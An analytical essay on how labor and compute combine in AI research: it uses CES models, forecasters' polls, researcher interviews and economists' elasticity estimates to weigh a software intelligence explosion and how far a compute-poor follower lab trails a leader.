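Human staff change this slightly. They supply some labor that uses no compute, so a small lab needs to devote a smaller share of its compute to AI researchers. Under Cobb-Douglas with *a* = 10, the leader in the example should put 48% of its compute into AI researchers and the follower 25%. The staff then have the same effect as an extra 0.1 units of compute at each lab, which raises the leader's total from 2 to 2.1 units and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.3. The follower's relative speed is 0.3/2.1, or 0.14.

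METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. But if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more compute so that they can test more ideas. After allowing for that extra compute, Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of the acceleration. By his formula, a lab whose researchers become ten times as productive goes 3.5 times faster if it can't buy more compute, and ten times faster if it can also run ten times as many experiments.

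### Help that a follower can't convert

When a lab splits its compute optimally between running AI researchers and running experiments, an extra unit adds the same amount to progress in either use. If the follower gets extra chips, it doesn't matter which it was short of, because it can divide the chips between the two. The distinction matters when help comes in only one form. For example, renting access to a rival's AI gives the follower more researchers but no chips for its own experiments.

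Suppose σ = 0.71 and the follower starts with the best split of its chips between AI researchers and experiments. Renting enough AI to match the leader's labor would speed it up by a factor of 1.2, or 1.4 if it then moved its own chips from AI researchers to experiments. Even with unlimited free rented researchers, its own chips would keep the factor below 1.6. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), matching the leader's labor would speed the follower up by a factor of 3.2, or 4.2 if it also moved chips. At σ = 2.58, the factor would be almost ten.

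Help with experiments has the opposite pattern. If the leader published its experimental results, or they leaked, a follower would need fewer test runs of its own. At σ = 0.71, a follower with enough of these results to raise its experiments to the leader's level would be 6.5 times as fast as before, or 8.9 times as fast if it then put all its own chips into AI researchers.

Epoch AI raises distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and talent as ways for labs with little compute to compete. Hiring better people adds labor, which adds little output in the CES formula if labor and compute are strong complements. Distillation is harder to fit into the formula because it does more than add labor by making the follower's AI researchers better. It also passes on some of what the leader learned from its experiments, and the formula has no term for that.

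## What do AI researchers expect a large cut in compute to do to their progress?

The result of the swap test depends on α and σ. No lab is likely to switch off nine-tenths of its chips just to measure them, so forecasters have asked researchers to guess instead.

### Two informal polls

The *Takeoff Forecast* of AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published in April 2025, uses two polls that they call informal and nonscientific. On Slack, six AI safety researchers estimated how much faster a researcher's work would go with ten times as much compute, and how much slower it would go with a tenth. On Twitter, 185 people answered the first question.

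| Compute, relative to now | Who gave the figure | Pace of research, relative to now | Exponent on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Twitter poll (185) | median between 1.2 and 2 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| 10 times | Slack poll (6) | median 1.18 (1.01 to over 1.5) | 0.07 |
| a tenth | Slack poll (6) | median 0.6 (0.2 to 1) | 0.22 |
| a tenth | the forecasters, for frontier labs | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| a thirtieth | the forecasters, for frontier labs | 0.22 | 0.45 |

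The last column assumes that the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to a power x if the staff stays the same. If a lab with a tenth of its compute works at 0.4 times its former pace, then 0.1^x = 0.4, so x = log 0.4 / log 0.1, or about 0.40. Each halving of compute then lowers the pace by about a quarter.

The 0.4 is the forecasters' own figure. They lowered the Slack median of 0.6 because the six Slack respondents seemed to need less compute than the people on Twitter, who may in turn need less than researchers at the leading labs. Lowering it is reasonable, because in a survey of AI researchers by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, heavier users of compute worried more that a lack of it would limit their contributions. The size of the adjustment is a guess, and the forecasters say they are speculating.

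Forecasters need this number to estimate speedups. Suppose a digital copy that works 30 times faster replaces each employee. The chips run no faster, so each copy has only a thirtieth of the compute for every hour it works. If workers with a thirtieth of the compute progress at 22% of the normal rate, the company goes 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times as fast, which the forecasters round to 7. With the six researchers' own median of 0.6, the same steps would give 14. Their lowest answer would give just under 3, and their highest, which was no slowdown, would give 30.

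The 0.4 is also an estimate of the relative speed of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and an equally good human staff. The Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights gives 0.32, so the forecasters expect such a follower to do slightly better than in the worked example. Anthropic's spending figures suggest an α above 0.5, which would put the follower's relative speed below 0.32.

The polls are much less informative about the follower's position once AI does the research. They survey people who work with today's mix of staff and chips, so the answers help estimate α, the weight of compute, but give little information about σ. Depending on σ, the same answer can mean that the follower's larger shortage is of labor or of experiments. Suppose researchers expect a pace of 0.4 with a tenth of the compute. If σ is 1, α is 0.4, and in the swap test the leader's labor would make the automated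 follower 4.0 times as fast, while the leader's experiments would make it 2.5 times as fast. If σ is 0.71, α is 0.29, and the leader's labor would make the follower 1.2 times as fast, while the leader's experiments would make it 6.3 times as fast.

The Slack answers give some evidence about σ. With a constant exponent, people who expect a tenfold cut in compute to slow them to 0.6 times their current speed should expect a tenfold increase to speed them up to 1.67 times, but the median answer was 1.18. They expect losing chips to hurt more than gaining chips would help, as happens when labor and compute are complements. A CES function with σ of roughly 0.6 and α of about 0.12 fits both medians. This estimate is unreliable, though, because it rests on answers from six people, who may have been thinking of their current projects, which extra chips can't speed up, and not of the bigger projects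 they would start with more chips.

Newer forecasts still depend on such guesses. The AI Futures Model assumes that ten times the experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, which is again an exponent of 0.4. That value comes from interviews and surveys. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameter values are based on empirical data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

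### Greenblatt's estimate for a fifth of the compute

In May 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how much a cut to a fifth of current compute would slow improvements in algorithms. His estimate covers both fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments.

He first considers a lab whose human researchers stay the same in number and quality. He assumes that progress is proportional to the researchers' speed to the power 0.5 times experiment compute to the power 0.5. With a fifth of the compute, research is then 5^0.5 = 2.2 times slower. He also works backward from the AI 2027 figures to an exponent of 0.43, which makes research 2.0 times slower. He concludes that it would be "maybe 2x slower."

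In a fully automated lab, the cut also reduces the number of AI researchers to a fifth. The remaining ones think as fast and as well as before, so only parallel labor shrinks. Greenblatt gives parallel labor a penalty exponent of 0.5, and labor as a whole has an exponent of 0.5, so the exponent on the number of researchers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding the exponent of 0.5 on experiment compute gives a slowdown of 5^(0.25 + 0.5) = 5^0.75, or about 3.3 times.

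| | Exponent on experiment compute | Exponent on number of AI researchers | Slowdown from fewer experiments | Slowdown from fewer AI researchers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's exponents | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Exponents from AI 2027 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The exponent of 0.32 matches a guess in the *Takeoff Forecast* that 30 times as many parallel researchers would speed up research by a factor of 3, since 30^0.32 is about 3. The two rows have the same total but split it differently between lost experiments and lost researchers. In both, losing experiments slows the lab more than losing researchers.

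Greenblatt rounds 3.3 up to 3.5 for two reasons. He expects experiment compute to have a higher exponent once AI does all the research, because labor is then plentiful. He also thinks a lab with less compute would run its AI researchers somewhat slower, and perhaps have worse ones. Losing chips would matter less if a shortage of data from outside the lab holds research back, but Greenblatt doubts that this makes much difference, partly because a lab with more inference compute can run more AIs to gather data.

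Slowdowns of 2 for the lab with human staff and 3.5 for the automated lab correspond to relative speeds of 0.5 and 0.29. Constant returns would give a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute a relative speed of 0.2. The automated lab's speed is higher entirely because of the parallelization penalty, so the size of that penalty is the main thing to dispute. With no penalty, the automated lab would slow down by a factor of 5. If extra copies added nothing, it would slow down by a factor of only 2.2, about as much as the lab with human staff. His reasons for rounding up are sensible, but he makes clear that the exponents are his judgment.

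### What five researchers said in March 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. At the time, AI assistants mostly helped programmers with short pieces of code.

The interviewer described a company in which 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has the same skills as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labor. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate. The company also gets enough extra compute to run all the copies, so the scenario leaves out one of the follower's two problems, having fewer AI researchers.

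Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labor would not speed things up enormously. Their estimates still varied widely.

| Researcher | Pace of AI progress | Gain if experiments never had bugs | Gain from smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
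| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | more than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 1.05 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

(The ranges in the second column cover different periods. Researcher 4, for instance, expected three years of progress in about four months but ten years of progress in three or four years. The gains in the last two columns apply to the experimental part of a project.)

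Estimates of the gain from smaller experiments ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small tests use little compute and mostly take up people's coding time, so a company with unlimited coders could run many more. Researchers disagreed about how much they could learn about large models from such tests. One pointed out that training on human ratings may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2 although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another said that fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, uses little compute and mostly requires talent. This kind of work would slow down least at a developer with less compute.

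Forethought found the five interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Their answers also depended on how the question divided up the problem. According to the *Takeoff Forecast*, their direct estimates of the overall pace have a geometric mean of about 5, but multiplying each person's separate gains gives an average of 14.

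The interviews were about all AI progress, including progress from bigger training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland credit training compute with about half of current progress, so they double the 5 to get a software speedup of 10. Under CES with α = 0.5, that speedup fits ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) if all 900 units of labor count in full. If the number of copies is instead raised to the power 0.5 as a penalty for crowding, effective labor is 30 × 30^0.5 = 164, and Cobb-Douglas would give a speedup of 13. We therefore can't tell from the interviews whether labor and compute are mild complements or each added copy contributes less.

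The AI 2027 forecasters used both the polls and the interviews to estimate how much an AI matching the best human researchers would speed up software progress. The polls led to a 26-fold speedup and the interviews to a 24-fold one. Kokotajlo and Lifland found the agreement surprising and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations multiply by the same 2.5, an allowance for every AI researcher being as good as the company's best human, which comes from another small survey. The poll calculation also includes the forecasters' own reduction from 0.6 to 0.4, without which the result would be about 50. A third method, which multiplied separate gains together, gave 417, and they set it aside as too high.

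### Companies with the same compute and less time

In the polls, respondents imagine having less compute but the same staff. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland instead imagine three companies with the same total compute but very different staffs and amounts of time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
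| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median at a leading lab | like a leading lab that hired quickly | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total use, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

(The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip.) AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical lab with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, so each does 50 years of work in a calendar year. They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so it should bring a speedup of at least about 10, and their best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be much slower but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's labs happen to be exactly at the point where extra labor stops helping.

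If they are right, σ can't be much below 1. At σ = 0.71 and α = 0.5, the maximum speedup is 5.7, which is below even the lower guess. Cobb-Douglas with equal weights fits better. The AI researchers are 50 times as fast. There are also 50 times as many of them, which counts as about 3.2 times the labor under the exponent of 0.3 that the essay assumes for such a large workforce. Together these give about 160 times the labor and a speedup of 13, and better researchers could account for the rest. A follower would then be slowed by its shortage of AI researchers as well as its shortage of experiments.

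Greenblatt and Lifland raise an objection themselves by comparing research to growing wheat. A farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Labs that divide their budgets sensibly between chips and salaries may be in the same position, with chips and researchers roughly in balance. They answer that AI research has kept going while compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model, so the range of compute in which both inputs matter can't be narrow.

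A commenter objected that research is limited by the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow ten-million-fold because the largest training runs grew along with the chips. A reply defending the essay said that an automated lab could aim for a smaller training run and do many experiments near that size. The lab might use a thousand times less training compute, a loss equal, by the reply's estimate, to a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress. A follower with less compute already has to aim for a smaller training run.

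A stronger objection, from another comment, is that labs have fitted their methods to the present ratio of people to chips, so any company that suddenly had a different ratio would do badly. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, but it can't complete a normal pretraining run (the long first stage of training) in a week. If AI research had always had SlowCorp's limits, pretraining would use far more chips at once and finish in a day, and labs would have automated much of the tuning that people now do by hand. A SlowCorp with those methods would still be slower than today's labs, but nobody knows by how much. The comparison with AutomatedCorp therefore starts from an exaggerated slowdown.

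The polls and Greenblatt's factor of 2 have the same problem, since both concern a sudden cut to a lab that has built its methods around plentiful chips. A follower that has had few chips for years has had time to choose research it can do with them, so these estimates probably overstate how far behind it is, as long as people do the research.

A more familiar objection is that AI researchers would duplicate each other's work. One commenter expected a thousand AI research groups to find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. The reply in defense of the essay was that the AI researchers are also 50 times faster, and that even with a harsh penalty exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would be worth a fivefold increase in speed. That is right for the comparison with a human lab, but it doesn't help a follower, whose AI researchers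 are as fast as the leader's and differ only in number.

### Newer interviews

Greenblatt and Lifland's argument has since gained wider support. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked ten times slower, and used this to argue that automation could bring large speedups. They describe the evidence that compute is a bottleneck as mixed. They think the limited data rule out a software-only intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether they must.

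Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, who doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. The sample is five times the size of Forethought's, but only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations.

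The interview questions were about automation, secrecy and regulation, so the interviews supply no new figure for a tenfold cut. Forethought's scenario treated the chips for running AI researchers as free, but in 10 of the 25 newer interviews, researchers brought up a choice between using scarce compute to speed up a company's own research and selling access to its models. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If that ratio is roughly right, a follower that uses its chips to serve customers gives up a lot of research labor, but keeping them for research means losing revenue that would buy more chips.

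## How easily does labor replace compute in other industries, and does that carry over to AI research?

Researchers' guesses give some idea of α but barely narrow down σ. Economists have estimated σ from data in other industries, usually for how easily workers replace machines and buildings. Most estimates are below 1. If AI research resembles those industries, a lab with plenty of AI researchers will soon be limited by how many experiments it can run.

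### The argument from manufacturing

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett drew this conclusion in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), which argues against the idea of a software intelligence explosion, also called a software-only singularity. In that scenario, automated researchers running on a fixed stock of chips find better algorithms, which let the lab run more or better automated researchers on the same chips, and progress keeps accelerating.

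Epoch AI had earlier estimated that this loop is about as likely as not to sustain itself if researchers' effort is the only input. Erdil and Barnett think effort is probably not the only input, because research also needs data from experiments. If labor and experiments are complements, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short, and continuing it then requires making more chips.

How soon that happens depends on σ. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used the 0.7 that economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett wrote that a σ this low would end a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold. They did not show their calculation, but one possible reconstruction, shown below, gives the same answer.

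They also point out that, of the software fields Epoch AI had compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter but, as they admit, doesn't show whether labor could replace them. Money could also explain both trends, since heavy investment in a field pays for chips and researchers at the same time.

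They also pointed out that software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment had already automated much of research without dramatically accelerating it. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that AI is already dramatically speeding up progress at the leading labs, and cites METR's study of Anthropic. Tadepalli calculated that extra compute explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, but few people would now call the effect of AI marginal. A large effect is still compatible with σ near 0.7, at which ten times the labor makes research 2.4 times as fast.

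### Research labs in general

Factories are a poor comparison for AI labs because a factory needs its machines for every unit it makes, while a lab needs its equipment to find something out once. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates σ for research itself, using US data for 1968 to 2019. Labor is the working time of scientists, engineers, programmers and others in research-related jobs. Capital is accumulated R&D investment, which is assumed to lose 15% of its value a year. Output is the number of new patent applications.

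They fitted the CES function together with a second equation for the ratio of research spending on capital to spending on labor. The second equation helps because σ determines how spending shifts when one input becomes cheaper. They also let the productivity of each input change over time, so that a newer, better telescope could count for more than an old one.

The estimate of σ depends on the assumptions about those changes in productivity. The two preferred versions let the productivity of research capital rise and fall in long swings, and they fit the data much better than the rest. They give σ values of 0.79 and 0.76 and clearly reject σ = 1. Four other versions give 0.74, 0.84, 0.99 and 2.53, and none of them can rule out σ = 1 at the 5% level.

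With α = 0.5, the two preferred estimates put the ceiling on research speed at 14 and 9 times the present pace. But they come with their own weights on capital, a third and 0.42, and with those weights the ceilings are 67 and 16. (The weights describe the middle of the period, so they are only a rough guide to today.)

Research in other industries is a closer comparison than manufacturing because researchers come up with ideas and use equipment, including computers, to test them. Growiec and colleagues conclude that ideas haven't become harder to find. They think the capital needed to find them has become scarce, and hiring more researchers wouldn't fix that. A trailing AI developer with many researchers and few chips for experiments would be in a similar position.

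The comparison still has weak points. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, and Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that firms have become more inclined to file them, though they got broadly similar results with two other measures of output. The capital series is also a loose stand-in for equipment, because official figures for R&D investment count the whole cost of research projects, including salaries. Finally, Growiec and colleagues treat AI as a form of research capital, perhaps the most promising one, whereas the models of AI labs treat AI researchers as labor. An estimate of how easily people replace equipment may not apply when the researchers are software running on that equipment.

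### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett in April 2025, in the Forethought essay that applied the CES function to AI research. He called it a rough research note. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to σ from 0.45 to 0.87 and a maximum speed of about 2 to 100 times today's. He treats these estimates as weak evidence and gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. One is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but that effectively increases the supply of compute and isn't evidence about σ.

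Most estimates of σ cover short periods, when firms have little time to reorganize. Over decades, the Cobb-Douglas model, in which σ is 1, describes economic growth well. Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Charles Jones, who suggested that firms can't use extra workers well at first but eventually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. This takes human firms years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks, in which case σ would look close to 1 almost from the start.

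It seems doubtful that an AI lab could quickly change how it does research, because it has to test a new method before relying on it, and the tests use chips, which are scarce. The long-run evidence for Cobb-Douglas is also ambiguous. Labor's share of income stayed fairly steady while capital per worker grew, which fits Cobb-Douglas, but the same thing would happen with σ below 1 if technology kept making workers more productive. Growiec and colleagues' figures come close to that pattern. Research capital grew about 1.3% a year faster than research labor, and the productivity of research labor grew about 1.1% a year.

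Davidson gives a deliberately extreme example, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which unlimited AI researchers replace experiments entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. In principle, then, labor can fully substitute for compute, and ρ can't be negative in the limit. This is true but doesn't help a lab whose researchers run on chips, because doing a training run's arithmetic in their heads would use far more computation than running it directly.

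**Extrapolation.** Davidson's strongest objection is that economists typically observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. The growth rates that Growiec and colleagues report imply a change of the usual size, with capital per researcher rising by a factor of about 1.9 in half a century.

Over such a range, the rival formulas are almost impossible to distinguish using output alone. With K = 1 and α = 0.5, doubling labor multiplies output by 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas and by 1.38 at ρ = −0.4. Multiplying labor by a thousand multiplies output by 31.6 and 4.9, respectively. The data do not show that σ stays constant from a doubling of labor to a thousandfold increase.

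This objection should lower confidence in any particular value of σ, including Davidson's own. But σ could fall as well as rise as labor becomes more abundant, so the objection is not a reason to think σ is higher than the estimates.

Economists measure what happens when firms add workers, but AI researchers might also become more capable or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. The formula with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 limits the speedup from any increase in labor to 5.7 times, so either the guess or the formula is wrong.

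The guess may well be too high. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* allowed a factor of 2.5 for a similar improvement, which is below the ceiling. The objection is still good, because a brilliant researcher can learn more from the same experiment, while many average ones may not.

Davidson thinks it implausible that the maximum speed of AI research is below 10 times today's, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. Researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, make every part of the software more efficient and have much better ideas. Few of these options have an equivalent in a washing machine factory. At α = 0.5, a ceiling above 30 requires ρ above −0.2, which is why Davidson prefers a range of −0.2 to 0.

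The range is therefore an intuition about speed expressed as a value of ρ, and it depends on α. If α were 0.3, a ceiling of 30 would correspond to ρ = −0.35, or σ = 0.74, which is close to the manufacturing estimate. If α were 0.6, the same ceiling would require ρ = −0.15. Researchers don't all share the intuition. In Forethought's 2024 interviews, only one of the five expected 900 times the labor to speed up AI progress more than tenfold, though the question was about AI workers no cleverer than the people they replaced. Davidson recognizes that a skeptic could accept a low maximum speed.

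Davidson suggests that AI research may resemble a choice among several routes, only one of which has to work, more than a CES function with negative ρ. A lab could extrapolate from small experiments, design better experiments, improve the tools around a model or have models generate better training data. It would choose the route that makes the best use of abundant labor, so the relevant ρ is the highest among the routes.

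Labor can replace compute in AI research if at least one approach that needs little compute leads to enough progress. The history of the field isn't encouraging. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss why the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (which activates only part of a model for each input) help only at large scale. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets might have overlooked both.

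### How likely does that make an explosion?

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is the compute a lab uses multiplied by the efficiency gains from better software.

The speedup needed for an explosion depends on how fast software already improves. At the three- to fourfold a year that Erdil and Barnett assumed, a 100,000-fold improvement takes about nine years, so fitting it into one year requires an average pace about nine times today's. At the tenfold a year in Epoch AI's newer estimate, it takes five years, so the required pace is five times today's. If ρ = −0.4, even unlimited labor can raise the pace to at most 5.7 times today's, which is too slow in the first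 case and just fast enough in the second. In practice, an explosion is probably impossible in both cases, since a lab never has unlimited labor and ideas get harder to find.

Davidson wasn't sure that he disagreed with Epoch AI's conclusion. Erdil and Barnett called a software-only singularity unlikely but said the evidence was too poor to rule out σ of 1 or more, and a probability of 10–40% is mostly consistent with that.

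### The ratio has already changed enormously

Greenblatt also argues from history. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while the number of people doing frontier research grew by three or four, or perhaps two after allowing for crowding and quality. If σ were well below 1, this difference in growth should have made labor a hard limit, and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share is growing.

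Some arithmetic shows how strong this is. Under CES, a lab that spends its money efficiently splits its budget between compute and labor in the ratio

α/(1−α) × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose research budgets are split evenly between compute and labor today, and that there was 10,000 times less compute per researcher in 2012. Compute should then have taken 98% of research budgets in 2012 if ρ is −0.4, 86% if it is −0.2, and 72% if it is −0.1. But AlexNet's three creators trained it on two consumer graphics cards, which cost far less than their time. In this simple model, if compute's share rises along with compute per researcher, σ is above 1. The larger of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is also above 1, while the other is near zero.

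Davidson found the objection compelling, and it moved him further toward ρ above −0.2. But he thinks it is much weaker if K counts near-frontier experiments, since a lab can probably run no more of these than it could a decade ago. He guesses that effective labor grew only about tenfold over the same period. If a 1% increase in either input sped up research by 0.5% at the start, then at ρ = −0.4 a 1% increase in labor would now speed it up by 0.28%. Extra labor would help less than before but still be worth paying for, which seems to match how labs behave.

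This response weakens one of Davidson's own arguments from the essay, that if near-frontier experiments were a real bottleneck, progress should have slowed over the past ten years as their number fell. At ρ = −0.4, halving the number of experiments while multiplying effective labor by ten still raises research effort by 46%. The lack of a slowdown is therefore weak evidence against the bottleneck, at least before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

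Greenblatt suggested another way to defend the skeptics' view: perhaps more compute always helps, but there is a maximum to how much labor can multiply progress, whatever the amount of compute. For example, there may be only so many ways to improve an experiment's design. He considers this somewhat plausible, although it implies that if compute and labor grew together for long enough, extra labor would stop helping. Davidson didn't find that so strange. If there is such a maximum, a follower would gain nothing from more AI researchers once it had enough to reach it, and the leader's surplus of them would be useless too.

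### An alternative to the CES function

A 2026 forum essay argues that the dispute over ρ is partly about the wrong formula. CES describes how much research a lab gets from its labor and compute at one moment, but whether progress accelerates depends on how the lab's ideas later make its chips and AI researchers more productive. The essay therefore favors a model in the style of Charles Jones, whose work on economic growth treats ideas as a stock that builds up and affects how fast new ones arrive.

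One way to write such a model is

growth rate of A = (A^m × K)^α × (A^n × L)^(1−α) / A^β

A is software efficiency, and K and L are the lab's initial compute and labor. As in METR's equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent m measures how much better software increases effective experiment compute, and n measures how much it increases the effectiveness of AI researchers. With a fixed number of chips, K and L don't change, so A's growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power mα + n(1−α) − β. Progress accelerates if that exponent is positive.

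Chan and colleagues cite estimates for three fields of AI research that correspond to a β of roughly 0.53 to 0.83. Suppose n = 1, so doubling software efficiency doubles effective labor. If m is also 1, the exponent is positive for any α, and progress accelerates. If m = 0, because useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the sign of the exponent depends on α. At α = 0.5, the exponent is slightly negative even with the lowest β, so progress gradually slows.

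Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made a similar calculation. With a Cobb-Douglas weight of about two-thirds on compute, the returns to research effort fall by a factor of about three, below the level an explosion needs. So σ = 1 removes the ceiling but isn't enough for an explosion.

The forum author considers n the most important unknown. Nobody can measure it yet, and no earlier technology offers a comparison, because better ideas in farming, for example, don't make researchers more productive. That is a fair reason to be cautious about forecasts. But the model multiplies powers of K and L together (the Cobb-Douglas form), which assumes σ = 1, even though the value of σ is what Erdil and Davidson disagree about. The author notes that the model can use a CES function instead.

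Doing so gives a possible derivation of Erdil and Barnett's claim. When σ is below 1, the weight on labor shrinks as labor grows, so an acceleration that starts can stop. Take m = 0, n = 1, α = 0.3 and the lowest β, starting from K = L = 1. At ρ = −0.4, the acceleration ends once software efficiency has improved 6.4-fold, less than an order of magnitude. At ρ = −0.2 it ends after an improvement of about 40-fold, and at ρ = −0.1 after about 1,700-fold. With α = 0.5 it never starts. These figures assume the version of the model least favorable to an explosion, since m = 0 means better software never gives the lab more useful experiments.

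In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) leave the exponents open and ask whether the combined effect of all the feedback loops is that a 1% improvement in software would speed up further improvement by more than 1%. In their framework, a shortage of experiments shows up as a loop that weakens over time, so acceleration at one moment doesn't guarantee acceleration later.

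In their rough calibration, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. That estimate reflects how much AI helps people today, when experiments may be less scarce relative to labor than they would be in an automated lab.

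### Where Epoch AI's authors stood in 2026

Erdil's view has shifted. In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the automation startup Mechanize, didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible and put their timelines at 2045 or later. By November 2026, Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

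Erdil named this as the main difference between him and Davidson, and he still thinks there is too little evidence for high confidence. His estimate of 10–20% falls within the range Davidson gave in 2025. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, though, because Davidson set no deadline and Erdil described the event more loosely, as something like ten years of progress in six months.

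Anson Ho of Epoch AI is similarly uncertain in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the source of the estimate of tenfold software progress a year. He calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive and the evidence for it shaky. His main evidence is about scale, not σ. In one set of experiments, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many innovations behave like that, much of the software progress measured so far came from bigger training runs, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips would lose that part of it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23. Ho also points out that earlier analyses probably underestimated software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion more likely.

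### What each side's σ means for a follower

The dispute is mainly about the leader or the field as a whole, but the answer also determines which kind of help is worth having for a follower. The table uses the earlier example, with α = 0.5, in which the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and the leader's AI researchers do 1,000 times the work of its staff.

| Source of the estimate | σ | Relative speed with human staff | Speedup from having the leader's labor | Speedup from having the leader's experiments |
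|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett, from manufacturing | about 0.7 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| Growiec and colleagues, research capital | 0.76 | 0.26 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Growiec and colleagues, research capital | 0.79 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Davidson, low end of his range | 0.83 | 0.28 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Davidson, high end of his range | 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The two sides disagree much less about the follower's speed than about the intelligence explosion. In every row of the table, the follower's speed relative to the leader is between 0.24 and 0.32 with human staff and 0.1 after automation. Even at the low end of Davidson's range, a shortage of experiments slows the follower much more than a shortage of researchers. At σ = 0.83, this is true for any α above 0.2.

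Nearer σ = 1, the answer again depends on α. If α is a third, as in one of Growiec and colleagues' preferred versions, experiments are the larger shortage whenever ρ is below −0.1. That condition holds for half of Davidson's range and almost all the economists' estimates. AI researchers are the larger shortage only if σ is very close to 1 or above it. Greenblatt's argument from history implies such a value when K counts raw compute.

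## What do the AI companies' own spending and hiring data show?

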